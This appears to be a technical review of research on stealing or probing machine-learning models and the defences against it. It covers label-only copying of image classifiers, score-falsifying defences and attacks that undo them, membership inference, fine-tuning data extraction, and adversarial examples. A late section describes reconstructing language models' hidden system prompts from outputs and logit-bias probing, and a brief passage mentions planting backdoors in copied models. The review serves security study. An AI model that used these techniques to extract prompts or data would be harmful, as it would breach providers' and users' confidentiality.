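*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) is the most thorough study of label-only attacks. It reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that scores produced better copies than labels in every paper that compared the two, though the size of the advantage varied greatly. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for seven attacks. InverseNet, ActiveThief and Knockoff Nets send real photographs from outside the target's task, and the other four generate their own images. The Knockoff Nets figures come from a re-test in *Extraction of Complex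 DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019).

| Attack | Queries (scores / labels) | Copy from scores | Copy from labels | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InverseNet | 10,000 / 10,000 | 77.8% fidelity | 75.4% | 2 |
| DisGUIDE | 20 million / 8 million | 94.0% accuracy | 87.9% | 6 |
| Sanyal and colleagues | 20 million / 8 million | 91.2% accuracy | 84.5% | 7 |
| Dual Student Networks | 20 million / 20 million | 91.3% accuracy | 78.7% | 13 |
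| ActiveThief | 10,000 / 10,000 | 77.3% fidelity | 64.2% | 13 |
| Knockoff Nets, re-tested | 100,000 / 100,000 | 88.2% accuracy | 53.6% | 35 |
| Hong and colleagues | 13 million / 6 million | 84.7% accuracy | 29.6% | 55 |

Withholding scores reduced one attack's performance by 2 points and another's by 55, so a test against a single attack is weak evidence of how well the defence works. The attacker chooses the method, and a sensible attacker who sees only labels will pick one that works well with labels alone. In ActiveThief, a copy trained on 30,000 labels reached 78.4% fidelity, slightly more than one trained on 10,000 sets of scores, so withholding scores roughly tripled the number of queries the attacker needed.

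### What an attacker can do with labels alone

Oliynyk and colleagues then ran their own attacks on targets that returned only labels. They trained three targets on CIFAR-10: a small network, SimpleNet (91.8% accurate), a larger one, ResNet-34 (93.6%), and a second ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet (97.1%). Against each target they trained 180 copies, one for each combination of three architectures, three sources of images, five budgets and four ways of choosing queries. This let them study five factors that earlier papers had usually examined one or two at a time: the target's own properties, the copy's architecture, the use of pretrained weights, the quality of the attacker's images, and the attacker's budget and choice of queries.

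Images and budget mattered a great deal. The table shows the accuracy of a copy that started from pretrained weights, when the target was the 93.6% ResNet-34 and the attacker picked images at random:

| Labels obtained | Target's own training images | Other pictures of the same ten kinds of object | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
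| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

The middle column probably shows the most realistic threat. An attacker rarely has the target's training data, but anyone who knows that a service recognises animals and vehicles can collect pictures of them. Only 18% of the earlier papers had tested this case. The copy came within about 4 points of the target with 45,000 labels, fewer than the number of pictures in the target's training set.

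In the first column, the best copy is more accurate than its target. Copies reproduce a target's correct answers much more often than its mistakes. One ResNet-34 copy reproduced 98.4% of its target's correct answers but only 21.1% of its errors. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies, which makes better models easier to imitate. This is a strong tendency but not a strict limit, since one of their copies agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of images, although SimpleNet classified only 91.76% correctly.

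A copy that leaves out the target's mistakes may be less useful for preparing attacks on the target. When Oliynyk and colleagues altered images just enough to fool the copy, at most 16% of the altered images also fooled the target. They suspect the alterations were too small. Yuan and colleagues, whose copies had learned from scores, used a different method of altering images and fooled the target more than 90% of the time.

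Pretrained weights, which anyone can download, help most when the attacker can make few queries. With 1,000 of the target's own images, a SimpleNet copy trained from scratch reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the pretrained copy in the table. With 45,000 images, the gap was only 5 points. The two copies also had different architectures, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the gap. The attacker didn't need to know the target's architecture, and at 1,000 queries a smaller copy often did better than one with the same architecture as the target.

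The generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Oliynyk and colleagues call this attack "data-free", although the generator learned from a huge collection of pictures and the attacker must know what to ask it for. Choosing the most informative pictures raised the copy's accuracy at 10,000 queries from 73.7% to 78.5%, but sometimes lowered it at 1,000 or 5,000. The best earlier data-free attacks using labels reached 84.5% and 87.9%, but needed 8 million queries each. An attacker who tests a copy on generated pictures may also overestimate its accuracy. Copies that scored about 95% on the attacker's own generated test pictures scored only 66–77% on real ones.

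Oliynyk and colleagues tested proactive defences, which are meant to spoil the copy rather than detect the attack. When an interface returns only labels, the provider has no scores to falsify and must change some of the labels, which gives customers wrong answers. The researchers therefore limited the changes to about 1% of labels. One defence added noise to each input, and the other classified a region around each input instead of the input alone. In most cases the copy lost no more than one point. Training the target from scratch, another suggested defence, didn't protect it either. They conclude that no current proactive defence can protect an image classifier against attacks that use only labels.

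That conclusion is broader than the evidence for it. Changing 1% of the labels was unlikely to do much when copies can already be trained from a target that gets 6% of its answers wrong. All the tests also used one dataset with ten classes. Still, the table is good evidence against relying on label-only access by itself, because every copy learned from a target that returned only labels. The study doesn't show how much withholding scores helped, since Oliynyk and colleagues ran no attacks with scores for comparison. They also doubt that monitoring would catch these attacks, because the queries look like pictures an ordinary customer might send.

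### Why labels are often enough, and when they are not

Companies usually train image classifiers on labels. If the target labels any picture sent to it, an attacker with 45,000 suitable pictures can cheaply build a training set much like the company's own. A copy that starts from pretrained weights has less to learn from those labels, because it already recognises edges, textures and common shapes. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, reports that Knockoff Nets worked well across different architectures, provided that both the target and the copy were pretrained.

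Withholding scores seems to help more when the attacker can make only a few queries. With 1,000 queries, Jagielski and colleagues' copy reached 90.6% on CIFAR-10 from scores, while the best comparable copy by Oliynyk and colleagues reached 84.5% from labels. The gap was smaller with more queries, as the copy trained on scores reached 93.3% with 4,000 and the copy trained on labels reached 90.2% with 5,000. This comparison is only rough because the training methods and targets differed.

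Withholding scores also helps more when the attacker lacks suitable pictures, as Sanyal and colleagues' results with drawn shapes suggest. A large number of classes probably makes the attack harder still. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, their target was 78.5% accurate. Their label-only copy reached 72.8% when the generator started from real photographs but only 43.6% when it started from drawn shapes. They did not run the drawn-shapes attack with scores, so scores might not have improved the copy. Still, labels alone would be a poor guide when there are many classes. If a classifier has 1,000 classes, 10,000 labels give an average of just ten examples of each, and none of them shows which classes resemble one another.

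A provider with a specialised classifier, such as one that grades medical scans, may gain the most from hiding scores because attackers will struggle to find similar images, but its customers may also need the scores most.

### What honest users lose

Scores let customers set their own thresholds. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to spot fraudulent payments, and missing a fraud costs it four times as much as blocking an honest payment. Blocking a payment with fraud probability p is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.2. A classifier that returns only the more likely label marks a payment as fraudulent only when p is above 0.5. The bank will then let through every payment with p between 0.2 and 0.5, though it would do better to block them.

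Without scores, users also can't rank results. A team that can check only 100 of 1,000 flagged posts can't start with the worst ones if all 1,000 carry the same label. Users can't tell when to distrust an answer either, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same reply. A hospital that sends doubtful scans to a specialist would have to send every scan or none, which is why OWASP makes an exception for medical decision support.

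Yuan and colleagues warn that showing only the top class gives ordinary users very limited information, but they did not measure the harm. The harm to users may well be greater than the harm to an attacker, who wants to learn the model's general behaviour and can make up for missing scores with more images. An honest user needs the score for one particular payment or scan, and labels for other inputs are a poor substitute. The user could estimate the score from slightly altered inputs, as an attacker can, but would have to pay for the extra queries every time.

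Rounding scores to two decimals would still allow most of these uses. The bank could keep its threshold of 0.2, and the hospital could still pick out the doubtful scans. But in Yuan and colleagues' tests, rounding to two decimals made no clear difference to the attacker.

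## Experiments on falsifying a classifier's scores

A provider that doesn't want to withhold scores can instead use output perturbation, returning false scores to degrade any copy trained on them. A provider can rarely tell from one query whether a customer is honest, so most methods alter everyone's scores and limit the harm to honest customers. Some never change the top-scoring class, while others accept a small loss of accuracy.

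Most methods also cap the total change, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the scores. If the score for cat falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and the score for dog rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the total change is 0.2. The largest possible total is 2, when all the probability moves from one class to another.

### The reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed a formula that pulls high scores down and pushes low ones up. It replaces each score y with

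ŷ = α · [ y − β · ( s(γ · s⁻¹(y)) − ½ ) ]

Here s⁻¹(y) is the log-odds of the score, ln(y / (1 − y)), and s is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. β sets the strength of the change and γ its shape, and α rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the photograph of a cat from the earlier sections comes out like this:

| | cat | lynx | fox | dog |
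|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.721 | 0.217 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Before rescaling | 0.674 | 0.281 | 0.194 | 0.203 |
| Score returned | 0.499 | 0.208 | 0.143 | 0.150 |

Cat still has the highest score, but dog now scores higher than fox, and the total change is 0.46. Even an attacker who knows β and γ can't simply invert the formula. True scores of 0.022 and about 0.089 both become 0.203 before rescaling, so several sets of true scores can produce the same reply.

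Lee and colleagues tested this on five image datasets and one of film reviews. The attacker had 19,200 queries and images from the target's own dataset. The copy's agreement with the target fell by at least 24 percentage points on every dataset, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 82% to 40%. The target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 75% to 73%, but the protected target gave the same label as the original on only 85% of those images, so at this strength the formula often changed the label.

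They claim that the defence either lowers the copy's accuracy by at least 20% or forces the attacker to make up to 64 times as many queries. The 20% applies to an attacker who trains on the false scores, and the 64 to one who ignores them and trains on the labels. The 64 comes from a test on handwritten digits without the defence, where a copy trained on true scores needed 300 images to reach 97% agreement with the original, and one trained on labels needed 19,200 to reach 96%. It therefore measures the benefit of hiding the scores altogether. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was only 4.

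Lee and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about the defence, again on CIFAR-10:

| Attacker | Copy's agreement with the target |
|---|---|
| Trains on the false scores | 40% |
| Builds the same formula into the copy | 10% |
| Uses a different measure of error in training | 18% |
| Trains a small network to undo the formula | 22% |
| Uses only the top label | 78% |
| Trains on true scores (no defence) | 82% |

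The attacker's more sophisticated countermeasures failed, but the simplest one, ignoring the scores and training only on the top labels, removed nearly all of the protection. It works against any defence that keeps the top label, so such a defence, like rounding, can never protect a model better than withholding the scores does. Lee and colleagues accept this limit and say they aim to force the attacker to rely on labels while leaving honest customers with some usable scores.

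### Prediction poisoning

A provider who wants more protection than label-only access offers must sometimes return a wrong label. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes a method that can do this. It chooses false scores by their effect on the training of a copy. At each training step, the attacker's program computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the copy's parameters. Honest customers don't train copies, so a change that mainly affects the gradient should harm them less.

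If y is the list of true scores, the method looks for a false list ỹ that maximises

‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

G is a table that records, for each class, how the copy's parameters would move to raise that class's score. Gᵀy is then the step that the copy would take after seeing the true scores, and Gᵀỹ is the step it takes after seeing the false ones. Dividing each by its length leaves only its direction, so the expression grows with the angle between them. The provider doesn't have the attacker's copy, so it computes G from a stand-in network with random parameters. For each query it then does the following:

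1. Compute the true scores.
2. For each class in turn, work out which way the stand-in would move if the answer gave that class all the probability.
3. Choose the class that turns the step furthest from its proper direction.
4. Mix the true scores with that class, using as much of it as the cap on the total change allows.

The half-trained copy from the previous section gives cat, lynx, fox and dog scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If we consider only its logits, dog is the class that turns the step furthest.

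| Share of "dog" mixed in | Scores returned (cat, lynx, fox, dog) | Push on the copy's logits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721, 0.217, 0.040, 0.022 | +0.121, +0.017, −0.060, −0.078 |
| 30% | 0.505, 0.152, 0.028, 0.315 | −0.095, −0.048, −0.072, +0.215 |
| 50% | 0.361, 0.109, 0.020, 0.511 | −0.240, −0.092, −0.080, +0.411 |

With 30% mixed in, the customer still receives the answer "cat", but training a copy on it lowers the copy's score for cat. With 50%, the customer receives "dog".

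The effect is weaker in a full-sized network. On CIFAR-10, changing the scores by a total of 1.0 turned the gradient by only 25 degrees on average, even though the provider in this test knew the copy's exact parameters. Only when Orekondy and colleagues allowed the maximum change of 2 did the average turn exceed 90 degrees, which would make the copy worse at each step.

Orekondy and colleagues tested the defence on six target models against four attacks, each with 50,000 queries. On handwritten digits, it cut the accuracy of a copy made with the Knockoff Nets attack from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target's accuracy fell by less than one point. On photographs of 200 species of bird, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the target's by two points. They also report that returning only labels reduced the copy's accuracy on the birds by up to 23.4 points. A provider could therefore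 have had about the same protection on that task without giving any wrong labels, although it would have had to withhold the scores.

They then let the attacker adapt, on CIFAR-10. Changing the copy's architecture, changing its training method and querying the same image repeatedly all failed to get round the defence. Repetition doesn't help because the method gives the same false scores each time. The attacker again did best by keeping only the top label, but the copy was still 9 points less accurate than it would have been without a defence. Against a variant of the method that never changes the top label, the same tactic recovered up to 100% of the copy's original accuracy. Label-only access by itself lowered the copy's accuracy by just 0.2 points on this dataset, so nearly all of the 9-point loss must come from wrong labels, which honest customers may also receive.

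### Adaptive misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, tried to spare honest customers by giving false answers only to unusual inputs. They observed that attackers who lack suitable pictures send unrelated or artificial ones, and that the target is usually less confident about these. Their defence treats the highest score, y_max, as a measure of how ordinary an input is, and returns

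y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν · (y_max − τ)))

f(x) is the target's true answer. f̂(x) comes from a second network, which Kariyappa and Qureshi trained to give low scores to the correct class. τ is the threshold, and ν, which they set to 1,000, makes the switch between the two networks abrupt. If τ is 0.7, the cat photograph with its top score of 0.721 gets an answer that is almost entirely true. A photograph with a top score of 0.69 gets one that is almost entirely false. To make the gap between ordinary and unusual inputs wider, they also trained the target to be unsure about a collection of unrelated pictures.

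The defence reportedly lowers the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. The most striking comparison used a dataset of 17 kinds of flower and a Knockoff Nets attack with 50,000 queries. The copy reached 14.3% accuracy under this defence, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. But both defended targets were about 91% accurate, compared with 98.2% for the undefended one, so honest users lost about 7 points.

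Kariyappa and Qureshi also found that copies of the digit and flower models were still close to 50% accurate when prediction poisoning was strong enough to reduce the target's own accuracy to zero. The false scores remained correlated with the true ones, so a copy could still learn from them, whereas scores from a separate network reveal much less.

The defence relies on attackers sending unusual inputs, but the results of Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that many won't. An attacker who collects pictures of the right kinds of object will mostly receive true answers. Honest customers sometimes send blurred photographs or rare cases, and the defence returns false answers to these. An attacker could also keep only the answers with a high top score, since these are more likely to be true. Kariyappa and Qureshi discuss this tactic and suggest adjusting the two networks' scores so that they look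 alike, but they did not test this.

Honest users can lose more accuracy than the headline figures suggest. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which presents a label-only attack, tested both defences on a CIFAR-10 target with 91.6% accuracy. At the strongest settings tested, adaptive misinformation lowered the target's accuracy to 85.1% and prediction poisoning to 89.5%.

### Gradient redirection

Prediction poisoning needs a separate gradient calculation for every class, which makes it slow when there are hundreds. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, found a faster method that also lets the provider choose where to push the copy. The provider picks a direction z in the space of the copy's parameters, then calculates how far one unit of probability on each class would push the copy along z. A single calculation covers all the classes and takes about as much computation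 as running the network three extra times.

The provider then moves probability from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest, until it reaches the cap. Suppose the classes, from lowest value to highest, are fox, cat, lynx and dog, and the cap on the total change is 0.2. Half of the cap, 0.1, can move. The provider takes all 0.040 from fox and the remaining 0.060 from cat, and adds the 0.1 to dog. The returned scores are cat 0.661, lynx 0.217, fox 0 and dog 0.122. Mazeika and colleagues proved that no other set of scores within the cap pushes the copy further along z. They use the same z for every query so that the pushes add up instead of cancelling out.

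They also tested the earlier defences against an attacker with pictures of the right kinds of object, between 30,000 and about 184,000 of them. Each defence could cost the target one point of accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the copies:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 64.5% | 59.7% |
| A random wrong class mixed in | 90.2% | 61.5% | 51.5% |
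| Adaptive misinformation | 89.6% | 61.8% | 46.2% |
| Prediction poisoning | 87.4% | 57.0% | 50.4% |
| Gradient redirection | 83.6% | 56.6% | 45.9% |

As expected, adaptive misinformation did little on CIFAR-10 once the attacker had suitable pictures. Gradient redirection did best in every column, but part of that lead comes from assumptions that favour the defender. Mazeika and colleagues trained the stand-in network on the attacker's own queries, and assumed that the attacker sends them all before training begins. A real provider would have to pick those queries out from everyone else's, and a provider that could do that could close the attacker's account instead.

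Mazeika and colleagues tested one adaptive reply, in which attackers with unrelated pictures keep only the classifier's top label. Copies trained on these labels were initially less accurate than copies trained on scores, but stronger settings of the defence harmed them less. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the defence withstands this reply because the copies were worse in most of the settings they tried. However, part of that loss comes from learning without scores, and would also occur if the classifier returned only labels.

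### Attackers who average the answers or undo the changes

An attacker who discards the false scores also discards whatever true information they still contain. Later attacks can recover this information. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that trains a network to turn false scores back into true ones. The attacker builds small models, applies the defence to those models' scores, and trains the network on the resulting pairs of true and false scores.

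In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison of these replies. One attack averages the target's answers to several slightly altered versions of each picture. Another, the partial Bayes attack, which they designed, uses a lookup table. It applies the defence to many possible lists of true scores, then averages the lists whose altered versions are close to the answer received. The table below shows the accuracy of copies of a target that recognises 256 kinds of object with 85.7% accuracy. The attacker sent 50,000 photographs. Defences with a cap could change the scores by a total of about 1.0.

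| Defence | Trained on the scores as returned | Top label only | D-DAE | Best of all the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 72.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9% | 72.5% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| Prediction poisoning, label kept | 66.2% | 72.5% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 76.2% | 67.2% | 77.4% | 82.8% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | 79.5% | 72.5% | 75.2% | 81.8% |
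| Scores withheld | 72.5% | 72.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 75.2% |

Prediction poisoning seems to set an attacker back by almost 17 points if they train on the returned scores as they are. The D-DAE attack reduces this to under 3 points, and the best attack reduces it to almost nothing. The reverse sigmoid defence does no better. Both defences hide information by a fixed rule, and an attacker who knows the rule can mostly reverse it.

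The figures in the last column are probably higher than a real attacker could achieve. Most of the highest come from the partial Bayes attack, and Tang and colleagues built its lookup table from scores close to the true ones, which an attacker wouldn't know. This makes the result for adaptive misinformation especially doubtful, because its false scores should have little connection with the true ones. D-DAE doesn't have this advantage, and it made little difference against adaptive misinformation. But even if we ignore the partial Bayes attack, adaptive misinformation protected this target no better than withholding the scores did, and it reduced accuracy for honest users by 1.5 points.

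Averaging was the best attack on the interface that returned only labels, since the labels of slightly altered pictures give a rough estimate of the missing scores. It raised the copy's accuracy from 72.5% to 75.8%.

ModelGuard-S, Tang and colleagues' own defence, keeps a list of sample answers for each top label. For each query, the provider computes the true scores and returns the first answer on the list that lies within the cap. If none does, it returns the true scores and adds them to the list. Many different pictures therefore get identical scores, and no calculation can recover the differences between them.

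The provider returns the first suitable answer instead of the nearest because the nearest can change as the list grows. In a test of the nearest-answer version, the attacker sent the same 50,000 photographs twice. The answers to 2,335 of them changed, and averaging each pair of answers brought the attacker about a third closer to the true scores.

ModelGuard-S can't protect the target better than withholding the scores does, because it keeps the top label. An attacker could reduce its answers to labels, run the averaging attack on those, and get the same 75.8% as when the scores are withheld. Tang and colleagues didn't try that combination, so their table shows ModelGuard-S slightly ahead (75.2% to 75.8%), with small leads on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as well. On the bird photographs, ModelGuard-S was slightly worse than withholding the scores (55.6% to 53.3%).

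The more an attacker can learn from the labels alone, the less these defences can achieve. Withholding the scores lowered the best copy's accuracy by 18 percentage points on the bird dataset, 7 on the 256-object dataset, 5 on CIFAR-100 and less than 2 on CIFAR-10. A provider with a ten-class model therefore gains almost nothing from falsifying scores unless it also falsifies labels.

The argument for ModelGuard-S is that its falsified scores are still of some use to honest customers. Tang and colleagues measured how well a customer could use the top score to spot pictures of a kind the target was never trained on, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The falsified scores achieved at least 0.8 when the cap was 0.75 or lower, whereas bare labels give 0.5.

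That benefit shrinks as the cap rises, and with two classes it can disappear. The bank, for example, blocks any payment with a fraud probability above 0.2. A cap of 1.0 lets the provider replace any score below 0.5 with any other score below 0.5, because the two class scores then change by at most 0.5 each. A payment with a fraud probability of 0.4 could come back as 0.05, and the bank would not block it. The bank could rely only on the label, so it would be better off receiving an accurate label alone than a score that looks precise.

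### Defences and attacks since ModelGuard

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use deceptive predictions against attackers who have no real data and generate their own queries. They consider earlier defences against such attacks ineffective and too narrow. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* presents a framework for breaking defences that alter a model's outputs.

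*Model Privacy* (2025) uses theory to derive the best defences, both when the provider knows the attacker's method and when it doesn't, and examines how much each defence reduces usefulness. It considers four kinds of learner, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to neural networks. Guarantees against an unknown attacker would be valuable because experiments so far have mostly shown that a defence works until somebody designs an attack for it.

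Another approach accepts that copying will happen and uses the false scores to plant something in the copy. Mazeika and colleagues showed that gradient redirection could make a copy give a chosen label to a secret picture, and the owner could later use that response as evidence of theft. Their demonstration required full access to the copy during training, so it shows only that the idea is possible. *HoneypotNet*, from 2025, defends a classifier by giving the copy a backdoor, which is a hidden flaw that a particular trigger sets off.

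## Experiments on other attacks that read a model's outputs

Providers also restrict outputs to stop attacks that don't copy the model. An outsider can use a model's scores to work out which records it was trained on, to reconstruct text the provider hid, or to design inputs that the model will misclassify. If withholding scores stops these attacks, it may be worthwhile even when it barely slows extraction.

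### Membership inference

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can reveal sensitive information. For example, if a hospital trained a classifier only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has the disease.

Classifiers tend to be more confident about records from their training data than about new ones. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues based an attack on this difference in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). The attacker trains several "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, they can train another classifier to tell the confidence scores of training records from those of other records. They then apply this classifier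 to the target's scores. A much simpler attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the target's confidence is above some threshold. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that this is nearly as accurate.

Jia and colleagues designed *MemGuard* (2019) to counter such attacks by adding noise to the scores. The provider computes noise that would mislead the attacker's classifier, and adds it with a probability that keeps the distortion within a guaranteed limit. They report that this worked better than earlier defences.

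Withholding the scores altogether ought to work at least as well against attackers who need them. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2020) showed that attackers often don't. Someone who knows a record's correct label can start with a crude test, guessing "member" whenever the target labels the record correctly. Suppose a target correctly labels every training record and 80% of new ones. On an even mix of the two, the crude test is right about all the members and 20% of the others, or 60% overall.

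A better test estimates the missing confidence by measuring how much the attacker must change a record to switch its label. This works because records that the model classifies confidently usually lie further from the boundary. In the two-input logistic regression described earlier, the input (1, 0) has log-odds of 2.5 and (0, 0) has log-odds of 0.5, so (1, 0) lies five times as far from the boundary.

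This attack did at least as well as attacks that used scores. For data other than images, Choquette-Choo and colleagues added random noise to each record and checked how often the label stayed correct. With 10,000 queries, this method came within four percentage points of attacks that used scores. An attacker who uses only labels can ignore noise added to the scores if it leaves the top class unchanged, so MemGuard has the same weakness as the reverse sigmoid.

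Accuracy on an even mix can hide many false alarms. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 people were in the training data of the target above. The crude test flags all 10, but it also flags 792 of the other 990, so only about one flag in 80 is right. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports that attacks using scores either raise many false alarms or have low accuracy, because classifiers often give similar scores to correctly labelled records whether or not they were in the training data. If so, the scores reveal less than early results suggested, and a provider gains less by hiding them.

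According to *OSLO* (2024), earlier label-only attacks typically need many queries and find few members when false alarms must be rare. Withholding scores may therefore help more than the four-point difference suggests against an attacker who needs to be nearly certain. However, *OSLO* also introduces a label-only attack that needs only one query per record.

A larger training set may protect people better than any change to the interface. In tests by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, every attack weakened as the training set grew, because the target model's accuracy on new records came closer to its accuracy on training records.

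### Reconstruction of hidden prompts

Many companies build products by placing hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's input to a language model. Language model inversion reconstructs a hidden prompt from the model's output. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* that the probabilities for a single next token can be enough to do this.

Much of the information is in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. Morris and colleagues replaced one word in a passage with a synonym and compared the model's probabilities before and after. Many words after the replacement, the probabilities of likely tokens had barely changed, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones. They also trained a small language model on 2.33 million prompts to turn lists of probabilities back into text. It recovered 23% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat, an open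 chatbot from Meta, word for word. A similar model trained on the chatbot's text replies recovered none.

That comparison made withholding probabilities look very effective, but later attacks did much better with text alone. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, introduced one that combines many ordinary replies. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved the attack on probabilities by following them over many tokens of the reply. The table shows the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each attack recovered exactly:

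| Attack | What the attacker sees | General instructions | Requests for code | Prompts from an Anthropic safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

Withholding the probabilities would therefore have prevented more than half of the exact recoveries in each column. Withholding them helps less with system prompts, which are what companies usually want to hide. On two collections of system prompts, Nazir and colleagues measured how many tokens the reconstruction shared with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their attack scored 38 and 34, compared with 25 and 32 for the text-only attack. Neither worked well, probably because developers train chatbots not to reveal their instructions.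 The base version of Llama 2 lacks that training, and for two of the three kinds of prompt in the table, asking it for the prompt worked better than analysing its probabilities. The best of 20 requests recovered 61.5% of coding prompts exactly, compared with 48.1% for Nazir and colleagues' attack. For general instructions, their attack did better (51.2% against 36.5%).

Publishing only the top few probabilities should stop the attack by Morris and colleagues, who found that reconstruction stayed poor until the attacker had almost the entire list. But some interfaces have a setting called logit bias, which lets customers raise the logit of a chosen token. An attacker can search for the smallest increase that makes the token the most likely one, and calculate its hidden probability from that.

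Nazir and colleagues greatly reduced the work this search takes. A language model computes its long list of probabilities from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so a small part of the long list contains all the information. They estimate that about 4,600 of the 100,277 probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo contain as much information as the full list. They also note that removing the logit bias setting would block their attack.

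Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and always choose the most likely token. Attacks that need very little text make even this doubtful. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes an attack that uses five replies and no training. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, use a single reply. They trained a model to work backwards from it, predicting each previous token, and report 65% exact recovery on a small chatbot, Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 25% for Zhang and colleagues' method.

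Those percentages aren't comparable with the ones in the table. Suhail and colleagues' score for exact matches is slightly higher than their score for shared tokens, so an exact match can't mean that the whole prompt was identical. They also tested only 100 prompts, and the 65% fell to 17% on Llama 2 Chat. Their results are still evidence that the text of a reply, which a provider has to return, can reveal much of a short prompt.

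### Extraction of fine-tuning data

Companies often fine-tune a language model, training it further on a smaller, specialised set of questions and answers. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who know some or all of each question and want the answer, or the reverse.

In a pilot test, none of 10,000 replies from a fine-tuned model matched the training answer exactly. But when Li and colleagues supplied the correct answer up to a given point, the model predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. The replies differed because one early wrong token changes everything after it. For example, if the training answer is code that begins with "def" and the model begins with "Here's", the rest will differ too.

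Token scores help the attacker because they show where the model's choice was uncertain. The attacker tries the second most likely token at those points, which produces several possible replies. The attacker then compares these with replies from a model without the fine-tuning, and keeps the two replies most likely to reflect the training data.

Using token scores recovered only slightly more than asking the questions and keeping the replies. Li and colleagues measured the similarity between recovered and true answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attacker knew the full question, the scores raised the similarity from 0.651 to 0.676 for code and from 0.390 to 0.445 for mathematics. The average improvement across all their tests was about 10%, so an attacker without token scores would still get most of the data.

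Li and colleagues' defence rewrites the logits so that every token looks certain. The provider raises the top token's logit until its probability reaches a random value between the attacker's threshold for uncertainty (0.8 in the tests) and 1. For example, if "Here's" has a probability of 0.45, "def" has 0.40 and the random value is 0.90, the provider reports 0.90 for "Here's" and 0.07 for "def", so the attacker has no reason to try "def". A customer who always takes the most likely token gets the same text as before. For customers who sample tokens at random, scores on a coding test mostly stayed within 3% of their previous level.

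Li and colleagues report this cost to customers, but not how much data the attack still recovers with the defence in place. The defence assumes that the provider knows the attacker's threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could ignore the reported scores and estimate the true ones by using several accounts to request the same next token many times. This would take far more queries, which a provider might notice. Even if the defence worked perfectly, the attacker could go back to asking questions and keeping the replies.

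### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. The model's scores help an attacker make one by showing whether each small change is working. The cat photograph from earlier sections scores 0.721 for cat and 0.217 for lynx, so cat leads by 0.504. If changing a few pixels cuts the lead to 0.490, the attacker keeps the change and tries another, continuing until lynx scores higher than cat.

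An attacker who sees only labels gets the answer "cat" before and after the change. They can instead start with a picture that the target already mislabels and move it gradually towards the original, checking that the label stays wrong. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that attacks of this kind take thousands of queries, while the strongest attacks that use scores take only dozens. At one query a minute, the limit in OWASP's example, 50 queries take less than an hour and 5,000 take about three and a half days. The attacker needs a new set of queries for every picture.

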